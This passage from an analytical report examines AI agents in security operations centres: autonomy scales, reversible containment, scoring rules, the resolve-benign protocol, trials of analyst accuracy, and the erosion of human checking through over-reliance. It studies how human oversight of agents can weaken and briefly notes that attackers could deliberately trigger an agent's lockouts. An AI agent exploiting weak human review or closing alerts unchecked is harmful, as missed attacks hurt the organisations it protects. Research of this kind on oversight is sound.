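A wrong closure is also harder to notice than a wrong action. An employee whose account the agent has disabled will probably call the help desk within the hour, but nobody calls about an attack that the SOC has closed as harmless. The SOC can reopen the ticket at any time, but only if it discovers the mistake.

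### Actions that can be undone

Some designs let an agent act alone only when someone can reverse the action. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that may isolate an email or end a login session by itself but needs a person's permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. The agent must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes, which an analyst can run from the ticket with one click.

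The system first tries each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network. This should catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which computers need to find each other by name. The copy may lack dependencies that nobody has recorded, so a measure that passes the test could still cause an outage.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. Wiping a laptop is irreversible even if three managers approved it. Scale matters too. An administrator can restore one account in a minute, but restoring 5,000 could take all day, even though the action is technically just as reversible.

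An undo button also helps only if someone can stop the agent in time. *RSA 2026* gives early results from a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. In the poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and another 32% thought they could do it within an hour. The question covered AI systems in general, so teams that run SOC agents may be better prepared.

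### A scale of autonomy for SOCs

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an address by hand |
| 1 | The AI suggests, and an analyst decides | The AI ranks alerts and recommends a password reset |
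| 2 | The AI prepares critical actions and waits for approval | The AI detects malware and asks before isolating a critical server |
| 3 | The AI acts, and analysts supervise | The AI deletes phishing emails and isolates infected computers |
| 4 | The AI runs the process, and analysts audit it | The AI contains ransomware and starts the recovery |

The university's agent was at Level 1. Microsoft's phishing agent needs no approval to close emails it judges benign but leaves the rest for analysts, so it is at about Level 3 for the first decision and Level 1 for the second. A SOC that gives each product a single level could overlook this difference.

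Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk and *T* is the analysts' trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on complexity and risk. Autonomy falls as a task becomes riskier or more complex, and rises with trust.

The formula gives trust too much influence. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the task is as complex and risky as possible. Raising trust from 0.3 to 0.9 then raises autonomy from 0.3 to 0.9, which moves the task from Level 1 to Level 4. The formula also ignores whether anyone can undo the action.

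People's trust in an AI depends partly on how well it explains its decisions. But in several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so people could give a persuasive agent more autonomy than it should have.

The framework also automates dismissal earlier than containment. The AI starts to dismiss false positives by itself at Levels 2 and 3, with analysts still involved, but an analyst must confirm containment at Level 2. That order makes less sense if the main worry is missing an attack rather than wrongly isolating a computer. Mohsin and colleagues illustrated their framework on a simulated network, so there is no evidence yet that SOCs make better decisions when they follow it.

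*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a simpler rule for agents that act under supervision. Each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit the damage. The paper separates what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do, so a more capable model would not automatically get more freedom.

### How AgentSOC chooses an action

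An agent could also compare possible actions and ask for approval only when the best one would be disruptive. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, describe a system that gives each action a score:

Score = (0.7 × containment) − (0.3 × business impact)

Containment is how well the action would stop the attack, and business impact is how much it would disrupt normal work. A SOC can change the weight given to each to suit its tolerance for risk.

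In one example, an attacker has stolen a finance employee's password and uses the account to request access to a finance database server that the account has never used. The system compares three responses.

| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's computer | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep watching | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

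The first action scores 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599. Isolating the computer scores higher than disabling the account whatever the weights, because it has higher containment and lower impact. It also scores higher than watching unless the SOC gives business impact more than five times the weight of containment.

The system then checks its plan against limits on business impact. It sends high-impact plans to an analyst and can carry out the others itself, after a dry run and with a way to reverse them.

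The formula leaves out the probability that an attack is happening. AgentSOC assigned a confidence of 0.74 to its leading explanation, a stolen password, but isolating the computer would score 0.599 even if that confidence were 0.01. One simple correction is to multiply containment by the probability of an attack. With the example's numbers, isolating the computer would then score higher than watching only if that probability were above about 8%.

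The system also ranks the actions as alternatives, although the SOC may need two of them. If the attacker has the password, isolating one computer may not stop them from logging in elsewhere.

AgentSOC rejected the innocent explanation because it found no recorded service or task linking the employee to the server. But the employee could have started a new project that nobody had entered in the system. Agents with the common designs described earlier made the opposite mistake by treating an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened.

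Roy and Singh tested the idea on 5,000 login events and an invented network of 50 machines, using GPT-4 to propose the explanations. The process took about half a second, but the system took no real actions, and the impact scores came from simple rules. The test shows that the parts work together, but not that the system would choose well on a live network.

### Should an agent contain an attack by itself?

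Practitioners disagree about automatic containment. In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one analyst feared a late response more than a wrongly locked account. A security chief said automation was essential because there were far too many alerts for people to handle.

Another analyst thought automatic action was too risky and doubted it was feasible. A SOC manager worried that a model might isolate a critical server or block a legitimate partner's domain. A security engineer wanted an analyst to review every assessment and did not yet see a case for fully automated handling.

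The analyst who feared delay worked for an in-house SOC, while the one who feared automatic action worked for a company that protects other organisations. This may explain some of the disagreement, because a provider that shuts down a customer's server by mistake could lose the customer. But the security chief who favoured automation also worked for a provider, and the comparison rests on only a few people.

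The breach at Capita supports the case for speed. An agent that isolated the infected device when the alert arrived, instead of 58 hours later, might have stopped the attack while disrupting one employee's work for a day.

Attackers may now move much faster than they did at Capita. In March 2026, Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a security conference that keeping a person in the loop is often "just too slow" against attacks by AI agents, and that a breach can take as little as 30 seconds (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). Google sells security products, so it has an interest in this argument, but no analyst could read a ticket and approve a response in 30 seconds.

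Some products already on sale can contain an attack without a person's approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that acts alone against threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high. How safe this is depends on how often the agent is right when its confidence is high.

The two sides may also have different actions in mind. Suppose waiting for approval during a real attack costs *D* on average, and containing a false alarm costs *W*. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, acting at once is cheaper when:

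*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

The figures below are invented, with *D* set at £20,000.

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false (*W*) | Act at once if the probability of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Lock one employee's account | £200 | 1% |
| Isolate a server that takes customers' orders | £100,000 | 83% |

With these costs, the agent should lock the account on fairly weak evidence but ask a person before isolating the server unless the evidence is very strong. A SOC could therefore accept both the first analyst's argument about accounts and the manager's warning about servers.

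The calculation assumes that false alarms are accidental. An attacker who learns what triggers the agent could set it off on purpose, for example to lock the security team out of its accounts during an attack. That risk would be lower with a limit on how many accounts the agent can lock in an hour and a list of accounts it may never lock without a person's approval.

### Approvals do not scale

Even when there is time to ask a person, there may be too many requests. If each of the 24,000 or more daily alerts at the American supercomputing centre needed a one-minute approval, the approvals would take at least 400 hours a day, which is about 50 people working eight-hour shifts.

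TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) makes a similar argument about organisations that will soon run thousands of agents.

People may also stop reading what they approve. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that when a tool works well, an analyst could skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the model makes most of the decisions without anyone noticing. The approval step would still exist, and the logs would show that a person had approved everything.

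The usual advice is that a SOC should reserve human approval for the most important decisions. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August called for human oversight of high-risk actions. At the same event, industry analyst Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that organisations need to think harder about where the human in the loop belongs. ISACA describes an emerging practice in which an agent pauses before any high-risk operation until a person approves it with a cryptographic signature, which records who gave the approval.

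A SOC can also group related requests. If an agent proposes blocking 12 addresses from the same attack, an analyst could approve them together and still see each one on the list.

A person could also approve a rule once instead of approving each action it leads to. One analyst said that in his SOC, one person writes a playbook, the written procedure for responding to an attack, and at least two people must agree before the SOC uses it. An agent could then follow the playbook without asking again. This suits routine attacks, but the reviewers have to foresee the cases in which the playbook would do harm.

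An agent could also decide familiar cases and pass uncertain ones to a person. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with simulated experts on a well-known set of network attacks, many of which were new to the AI. The AI alone scored 33.4%. Passing unfamiliar cases to the expert raised the score to only 35.2%, but letting the expert and a second AI investigate together raised it to as much as 96.2%. Requiring a person's approval is of little use if that person knows no more than the agent, although real analysts may do better or worse than simulated ones.

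All of these replies depend on identifying the risky decisions correctly. If "high-risk" includes only actions such as disabling an account, the agent can close any number of alerts without a person's approval. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach at 3CX, a business phone company, to argue that SOCs should test the evidence behind an agent's verdicts before letting it close alerts.

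### The resolve-benign protocol

Microsoft's phishing agent already closes the alert for every email it judges benign by itself, and analysts review only the emails it judges malicious. Bono calls this the resolve-benign protocol.

Bono used data from the phishing triage trial to calculate what would have happened under this protocol, which no group in the trial followed. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono combined their answers on the emails the agent called malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the rest.

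His main measure was true positives (attacks correctly identified) per minute of analyst time. The table compares the protocol with analysts who had no agent.

| Share of emails that were attacks | Agent's accuracy | True positives per minute, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times as many |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Accuracy of 80% here means that the agent catches 80% of attacks and that its verdicts of "malicious" are correct 80% of the time. Bono says this is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, so the second row is probably a better guide to normal use than the first. The first row is based on the agent's perfect score on the trial's small sample of attacks.

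The protocol accounted for 79–84% of the gain according to the paper's text, or 78–87% according to its table. The rest came from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and explanations. Most of the gain therefore came from analysts not reading the emails that the agent called benign.

That is a real benefit, because analysts can spend the time on other work. But true positives per minute does not count missed attacks, so a SOC that investigated only its most obvious attacks would also score very well.

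### Does the protocol miss more attacks?

Bono therefore also compared recall, the share of attacks caught. With a perfect agent, recall rose from 79% without the agent to 88% under the protocol. With an 80% accurate agent, it fell to 70%. After Bono adjusted for analysts' experience, the fall was four percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). He concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection.

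The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in recall from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either way, and this result is too imprecise to answer it.

The adjustment also reduced the fall from nine points to four. The shortage of junior analysts in the group with the agent accounts for only about one of those five points, and the paper does not explain the rest. Its breakdown of errors implies a recall of 82% for analysts without the agent, not 79%, which would make the unadjusted fall larger.

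It is more useful to compare the protocol with analysts who have the agent but still read everything. Suppose there are 100 attacks and the agent flags 80 of them. At the trial's rates, analysts would confirm about 70 of those. Under the protocol, the agent would close the other 20 without anyone seeing them. If analysts reviewed those 20 alongside the agent's benign verdict, they would catch about 11 more, for a total of about 81.

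Bono argues that reviewing benign verdicts has little benefit because analysts usually agree with the agent. But a protocol without this review would miss all of the attacks that analysts still caught through it.

### What reviewing benign verdicts would cost

Whether those catches justify the work depends on how long the reviews take. The next table scales up the earlier example to 10,000 emails that the agent labels benign, 5% of which are attacks, and adds review time and the option of no review. The calculation is not in Bono's paper. The figures for reviewers who do not see the verdict come from the trial's Control group.

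| Rule | Attacks missed (of 500) | False alarms (of 9,500 harmless emails) | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review (resolve-benign) | 500 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Review with the verdict visible | 230 | 1,330 | 308 hours |
| Review without seeing the verdict | 85 | 3,325 | 396 hours |

The times assume that analysts who see the verdict spend 1.8 minutes on a harmless email and 2.8 on an attack, compared with 2.4 and 1.9 for those who do not. (The paper mislabels these minutes as seconds.)

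No rule is best on all three measures. The next table compares the rules' total costs, assuming that an analyst's time costs £40 an hour and each false alarm costs another £50 to sort out. It uses three possible costs for a missed attack, with the cheapest rule for each in bold.

| Rule | Missed attack costs £100 | Missed attack costs £500 | Missed attack costs £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | **£50,000** | £250,000 | £2,500,000 |
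| Verdict visible | £102,000 | **£194,000** | £1,229,000 |
| Verdict hidden | £191,000 | £225,000 | **£607,000** |

With these costs, resolve-benign is cheapest if a missed attack costs less than about £290 on average. Review with the verdict visible is cheapest between £290 and £710, and review with the verdict hidden is cheapest above that.

Few SOCs know how much a missed phishing email costs them on average. Many do no harm, because the employee who reported the email was already suspicious. The danger comes mainly from colleagues who received the same message. But if one missed attack in 1,000 leads to a breach that costs £1 million, the average is at least £1,000.

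The best rule also depends on how often the agent's benign verdicts are wrong. If *q* is the share of them that are attacks, and review time costs nothing, review with the verdict visible is better than no review when:

cost of a missed attack ÷ cost of a false alarm > 0.14(1 − *q*) ÷ 0.54*q*

The 0.14 is the share of harmless emails that analysts wrongly flagged after a benign verdict, and the 0.54 is the share of attacks they caught. When analysts do not see the verdict, these shares rise by 0.21 and 0.29. Using these increases in place of 0.14 and 0.54 shows when hiding the verdict is better still.

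| Attacks among benign verdicts | Review is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than | Hiding the verdict is better if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 false alarms | 14 false alarms |
| 2.7% | 9 false alarms | 26 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 259 false alarms | 723 false alarms |

The middle row shows what an 80% accurate agent would produce if 12% of reported emails were attacks, as they were in Microsoft's sample. In the last row, only one benign verdict in 1,000 is wrong, which makes resolve-benign much easier to defend.

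The trial probably makes human review look worse than it would be in practice, because the analysts came from outside Microsoft. People who knew the company's normal mail would probably raise fewer false alarms.

Bono planted the agent's errors, which probably makes review look more effective than it is. An attack that fools the agent may also be harder for a person to recognise, so analysts might catch a smaller share of real errors than they did in the trial.

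If analysts could catch more attacks by spending those 300 or 400 hours on other alerts, resolve-benign could be the safer choice even where missed attacks are expensive.

### Blind review of a sample

A SOC can also let the agent close emails it judges benign and have analysts review a random sample without seeing the agent's verdict. At the trial's rates, reviewing 500 of the 10,000 emails would take about 20 hours. The sample would contain about 25 attacks. Analysts would catch 21 of them and raise 166 false alarms.

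Reviewing the sample would stop only about 4% of the 500 attacks, so it is a poor substitute for full review. Its main use is to estimate how often the agent is wrong. Someone would have to check the 187 flagged emails more carefully to separate the attacks from the false alarms. If they confirmed 21 attacks, the SOC could allow for those its reviewers had missed and estimate that between 3% and 8% of the agent's benign verdicts were wrong. It could then use the cost calculation to decide whether to review more of those verdicts.

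A random sample works less well when errors are rare. If only one benign verdict in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing no attacks. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes and found no attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 attacks in every 10,000 emails.

The SOC could add a second group chosen for risk, such as emails sent to people who can approve payments. Analysts would review all of these without seeing the verdict, because a missed attack there would do more damage than average. The SOC should keep the two groups' results separate, since the error rate among high-risk emails would not apply to the rest.

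## What does regular use do to analysts' speed, accuracy and skill?

Reviewing a sample of an agent's verdicts is useful only if the reviewers can still investigate an alert without the agent. Nobody has measured whether analysts can still do this after a year of regular use. Most of the experiments described so far tested people in one or two sittings, and the analysts at the university had their agent for only four months. There is better evidence about analysts' speed.

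### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, randomly assigned 148 security staff to investigate alerts with or without an agent made by Dropzone AI. The participants in the study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), had varying experience of SOC work and incident response.

Everyone investigated the same two simulated alerts. The first concerned access to an S3 bucket, a storage area in Amazon's cloud. The second concerned failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts, a possible sign that someone was trying stolen passwords. According to Dropzone AI, both were escalated (tier 2) alerts. The control group used Amazon GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, two conventional monitoring tools.

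The researchers counted a conclusion as accurate if the participant correctly judged whether the case needed further action. They scored completeness against seven criteria taken from experts' model answers, with no partial credit. The figures in the next table come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025).

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on the storage alert | 68% | 97% |
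| Accurate on the login alert | 63% | 85% |
| Change in completeness from first alert to second | −29% | −16% |
| Change in length of the steps described | −27% | +7% |
| Change in length of the conclusion | −20% | −14% |

Participants with the agent were also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

Published accounts differ on the control group's accuracy. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives it as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the agent's advantage to 11 and 4 points. With about 74 people in each group, a four-point gap could easily be chance. A Cloud Security Alliance press release (2025) also reverses the order in the table, giving the gains as 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second. The lower control figures are probably right, because they produce the alliance's headline range of 22–29%.

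Dropzone, a corporate member of the alliance, supported the project. The alliance states that Dropzone had no influence on the content and that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Still, the press release credits the finding to both organisations, and Dropzone uses it in marketing as proof that its product works.

The alliance doesn't mention any wrong agent output, planted or accidental, in its accounts of the trial. The trial therefore shows how much an agent helps when it is apparently right, but not how many of its errors analysts would catch. In the phishing triage trial, which included planted errors, a wrong verdict of "benign" led many analysts to miss an attack.

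Averaged over the two alerts, participants were right 91% of the time with the agent and 65.5% without it. By a rough calculation, if analysts accepted every wrong conclusion the agent gave them, the agent would have to be wrong on more than 28% of alerts before they did worse with it than without it. That limit falls to about 8% if the control group's accuracy was really 86% and 81%.

The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight and assumes that the alerts the agent gets wrong are no harder than others for a person working alone. A SOC that worries mainly about missed attacks would want a lower limit.

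### Is it fatigue?

The alliance attributes the drop in completeness between the two alerts to fatigue, and concludes that the agent halved that fatigue. But the second alert may have been harder, or its seven criteria may have been easier to overlook. A group that took the alerts in the opposite order would have separated the effect of fatigue from differences between the alerts, but the alliance describes no such group.

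The accuracy results suggest the opposite. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points among participants with the agent and by five among those without. If these drops reflect fatigue, the agent made it worse. Two alerts are too few to support either conclusion. A better test would last a full shift and vary the order of the alerts.

The length of the reports is also weak evidence. Analysts can include the agent's findings, so a long report may reflect the agent's thoroughness more than their own.

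The analysts' confidence ratings can't show whether anyone relied on the agent too much, because confidence evidently did not follow accuracy. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although about a third of the control group's conclusions were wrong, on the alliance's figures. Virtualization Review nevertheless takes the ratings as a sign that the gains did not come from over-reliance.

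### Time saved at the university

In the university SOC study, Banstola and colleagues measured the time from when an analyst loaded a ticket into the agent to when the analyst closed it. The median was 11.5 minutes, but times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days because timing continued through other alerts, handovers and the ends of shifts. One light user's only ticket took 1,530 minutes, or just over a day.

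Three analysts closed enough tickets for a useful comparison. The SOC had no record of when analysts started tickets they handled without the agent, so the researchers used estimates the analysts gave in interviews before they got access to the agent.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median with the agent | Estimated time by hand | Saving reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
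| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

From these figures, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent reduced the time taken by 30–50%. The estimate fits A3 best, because A3's median time was about half the usual manual time. For A2, the saving could be from 1% to 50%, depending on which end of the range is more accurate.

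A5's figures hardly support a saving. The measured median was more than twice A5's estimate for a routine ticket and about the same as the low estimate for a complex one. A5 can't have saved ten minutes on tickets that take eight, so the claimed ten-minute saving makes sense only if most of A5's tickets were complex. In that case, a ticket that took 20.6 minutes with the agent would have taken about 31 by hand, a saving of a third.

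Interruptions make the agent look slower than it was, but other factors could make it look faster. People often misjudge how long routine work takes, and these analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, possibly the ones it would finish quickly. A3 also said the agent could take a while to write its report. An analyst might do something else in the meantime, so a ticket may stay open for longer than anyone spends working on it.

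The agent probably saved some time, since all three analysts said it did and kept using it voluntarily. How much time it saved is uncertain, and the study cannot show whether faster tickets were as accurate as slower ones.

### Microsoft's earlier studies

Microsoft had found a similar saving with an earlier kind of assistant for security staff, Security Copilot. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied its use with data from working SOCs. Three months after organisations adopted Security Copilot, their average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower relative to a control group.

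The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose adopters cut their average from ten hours to six, while other organisations cut theirs from ten to nine. The tool presumably didn't cause the others' one-hour improvement, so the method attributes only three hours of the adopters' four-hour improvement to the tool.

Comparing the two groups is valid if they would have changed at the same rate without the AI assistant. An organisation that buys an AI assistant may also be hiring staff or replacing old systems, and Bono and colleagues acknowledge that such unobserved differences prevent them from establishing cause.

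Another weakness of resolution time is that the average improves when an analyst wrongly closes a real attack after two minutes. The phishing triage trial later used a somewhat better measure, attacks correctly identified per minute.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono, 2024) tested the assistant in a randomised experiment, which makes it easier to tell whether the assistant caused the differences in performance. People with the assistant were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time than those without it. On questions that needed a written answer, they found about two and a half times as many relevant facts in 61% less time. But the participants were IT administrators who worked on accounts and devices, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a SOC analyst would judge an attack.

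### Faster work, modest value

Many SOCs report limited value from AI, despite these reported time savings. In early 2026, about 200 SOCs answered a survey for SOC-CMM, a model SOCs use to rate their own maturity. About 10% reported excellent value from AI, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026). The survey covered many kinds of AI, including chat assistants and older machine learning.

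The article is a contributed piece promoting Conifers, which sells AI agents to SOCs. It attributes the poor results to separate AI features that do not share information, the problem Conifers offers to solve, but the reported figures do not test that explanation. The figures show that 65% of the SOCs used AI without customising it, and the article reports that this group got the least value. This fits practitioners' complaints that general-purpose models knew too little about their networks.

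A survey by another vendor, Prophet Security, is more positive. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 72% of teams running AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Of the 250 respondents, 40% ran AI in their SOC, so the figure describes about 100 teams. The survey also found that 46% of the teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them, but Prophet Security sells ready-made tools and so has a commercial interest in that result.

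Both survey results can be true. A SOC might investigate each alert a quarter faster and still see only "some value" if its analysts spend the saved time checking the agent's work, or if investigation was never the main source of delay.

How SOCs organise the work may also matter. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 security and IT professionals and found that 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The other users had no agreed rules for when to check the output. SOC analysts were the largest group of respondents, with 86 (SANS, 2026).

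### How checking could fade

Habits form more easily when nobody has set rules. In Thurner and colleagues' practitioner interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest among the risks of language models. A few admitted they did not always verify a model's output. Participants named seven human factors that lead to over-reliance. The last column of the table is an inference about how each factor might change with regular use.

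| Cause | How it leads to over-reliance | Likely change over months |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more | Falls if they keep learning |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Grows |
| Normalisation | As trust rises, behaviour drifts towards uncritical acceptance | Grows |
| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut | Follows the workload |
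| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less energy for critical thought | Falls if the agent removes tedious work |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be coherent | Changes little |
| Identification | Analysts who share a decision with a machine feel less accountable | Probably grows |

The SOC manager who described reviews being skipped one by one thought the habit would start outside work, with people finding that a language model works in daily life and bringing that trust to their job. Thurner and colleagues classed this as something the manager anticipated, not something the manager had seen.

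The prediction is plausible because analysts who check an agent's work rarely find an error. Suppose an agent is wrong on 2% of tickets. An analyst who never overlooks an error still has a 36% chance of checking 50 tickets in a row and finding nothing wrong. For an analyst who notices only half of the errors, the chance is 61%, and that analyst will come to believe that the agent makes half as many errors as it does. If the analyst then stops checking, a missed attack may not come to light for months, so nothing corrects the belief.

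Regular use could also make analysts better at checking. Someone who has read 500 drafts may know that the agent handles reputation lookups well but tends to stop after an empty search, and can focus their checking on those cases. A SOC that saw its analysts spend less time on each draft could not tell whether they had become better at checking or less careful.

The analyst at the university who had stopped working tickets without the agent was its heaviest user. When the agent was down for maintenance, this analyst and the other two heavy users asked when it would be back. Banstola and colleagues interpret such remarks as signs that the agent had become part of normal work. They do not report how well these analysts handled tickets during the outages compared with when the agent was available, which would have been more informative.

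### Which skills are at stake?

An analyst who hands work to an agent loses practice at several tasks. Copying an address from one browser tab to another teaches little after the first week. Practice at writing log queries is worth more, because skill with central log systems was the technical skill that SOCs most wanted in new staff in Crowley's survey. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that the chief's central log system now writes these queries, which was "extremely helpful because I don't need any technical knowledge".

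Someone who has never written a query will find it hard to tell whether an empty result means nothing happened or the agent searched the wrong place. In benchmarks, agents often confused the two themselves. Analysts who no longer need to write queries may still need that skill to spot a bad search.

Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output. Thurner and colleagues note that this conflicts with the common view that language models help junior staff most. Both could be true, since juniors may gain the most from correct output but also lose the most from errors. The mammogram experiment had a result close to this, in that experience made a clear difference only when the suggested rating was wrong.

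### Do juniors learn faster, or learn less?

The case that agents can teach analysts rests mostly on reports from people who have tried related tools. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had deployed an assistant that answers questions from the company's own documents and writes training exercises for each skill level. It was meant especially for an office in India with high turnover. The chief said new analysts now settled in much faster. An engineer at another large company had given juniors a searchable knowledge base with a chat interface, and said that senior staff have more time for important work when juniors take their questions to it. That may be efficient, but it also gives seniors fewer chances to find out what a junior has misunderstood.

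A2, an experienced analyst at the university, said that the agent reduced the time spent on "boring procedural tasks" and left more for analysis. This is one analyst's impression, and nobody measured whether the analysis improved. Tariq and colleagues found some evidence of learning in their phishing task, though practice could explain part of it.

An analyst in the practitioner interviews expected skills to erode, as people's skill with paper maps has, and warned of a SOC that "raises a generation that relies on it [LLMs] 100%". *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering*, Munshaw's blog post for the security company Sophos, relays a similar warning about professionals who can supervise AI but cannot work without it. Both warnings are predictions. No study has yet found that using an agent caused SOC analysts to lose skill, but none has looked for this over a long enough period.

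The two sides may disagree largely because they have different tools in mind. The optimistic reports mostly concern assistants that junior analysts question while they do the work. An agent that delivers a finished investigation takes away the practice of investigating. A student who asks a tutor about a step in a proof probably learns more than one who receives the whole proof and signs it, and the same could be true of analysts handling alerts.

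Student analysts at the university's SOC stay for one to two years. The agent's first users there had already learned to investigate by hand. If the SOC gave the agent to every new student on the first day, within about two years hardly any student there would have learned the job without it, and the two full-time analysts and the managers might be the only people left who had.

Agents could also affect whether a SOC keeps the analysts it trains. When Crowley asked for the most effective way to retain staff, 26% of respondents chose meaningful work, 24% career progression and 14% money. An agent that takes over the copying and pasting could make the job more attractive, but if it also takes over the investigation and leaves people to approve drafts, it could drive out the analysts who are best at catching its mistakes.

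### A study that could settle the matter

Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. They would vary whether the model gives reasons, sources or a confidence level. This would help explain over-reliance during the test, but researchers would have to follow the same analysts for much longer to find out how regular use affects their skill.

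They could recruit new analysts at several SOCs and randomly assign them to three groups for a year.

| Group | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|
| Manual first | Investigate by hand | Use the agent |
| Agent from the start | Use the agent | Use the agent |
| Mixed | Use the agent, but work by hand one day a week | The same |

Every three months, all the analysts would take two tests on recorded cases with known answers. In the first, they would investigate without the agent. In the second, they would review the agent's drafts, some with planted errors. Most of these errors should be wrong benign verdicts, including some where the agent had failed to search for the decisive record. The cases would have to be new each time, and the researchers would also record how long each case took.

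If analysts who had the agent from the start did as well as the others on both tests, the fear about juniors would look exaggerated. If they did worse alone but caught just as many planted errors, a SOC might accept the loss and plan for days when the agent is unavailable. If they did worse on both tests, that would be a strong reason to teach manual investigation first. The mixed group's results would show whether one day a week is enough to prevent any harm to analysts' skills.

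Such a study would need more people than one SOC can supply. If one group catches 70% of planted errors and another catches 60%, researchers would need about 350 test cases per group, or 18 analysts with 20 cases each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But an analyst who misses one error is more likely to miss others, and even a modest correlation of this kind raises the number to about 50 analysts per group. The university's SOC employs 10 to 20 students at a time.

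Some analysts would also leave during the year, perhaps more from one group than another, and the agent's vendor would probably replace its model. The researchers could keep the test drafts unchanged so that they did not mistake an improvement in the model for an improvement in the analysts' skill.
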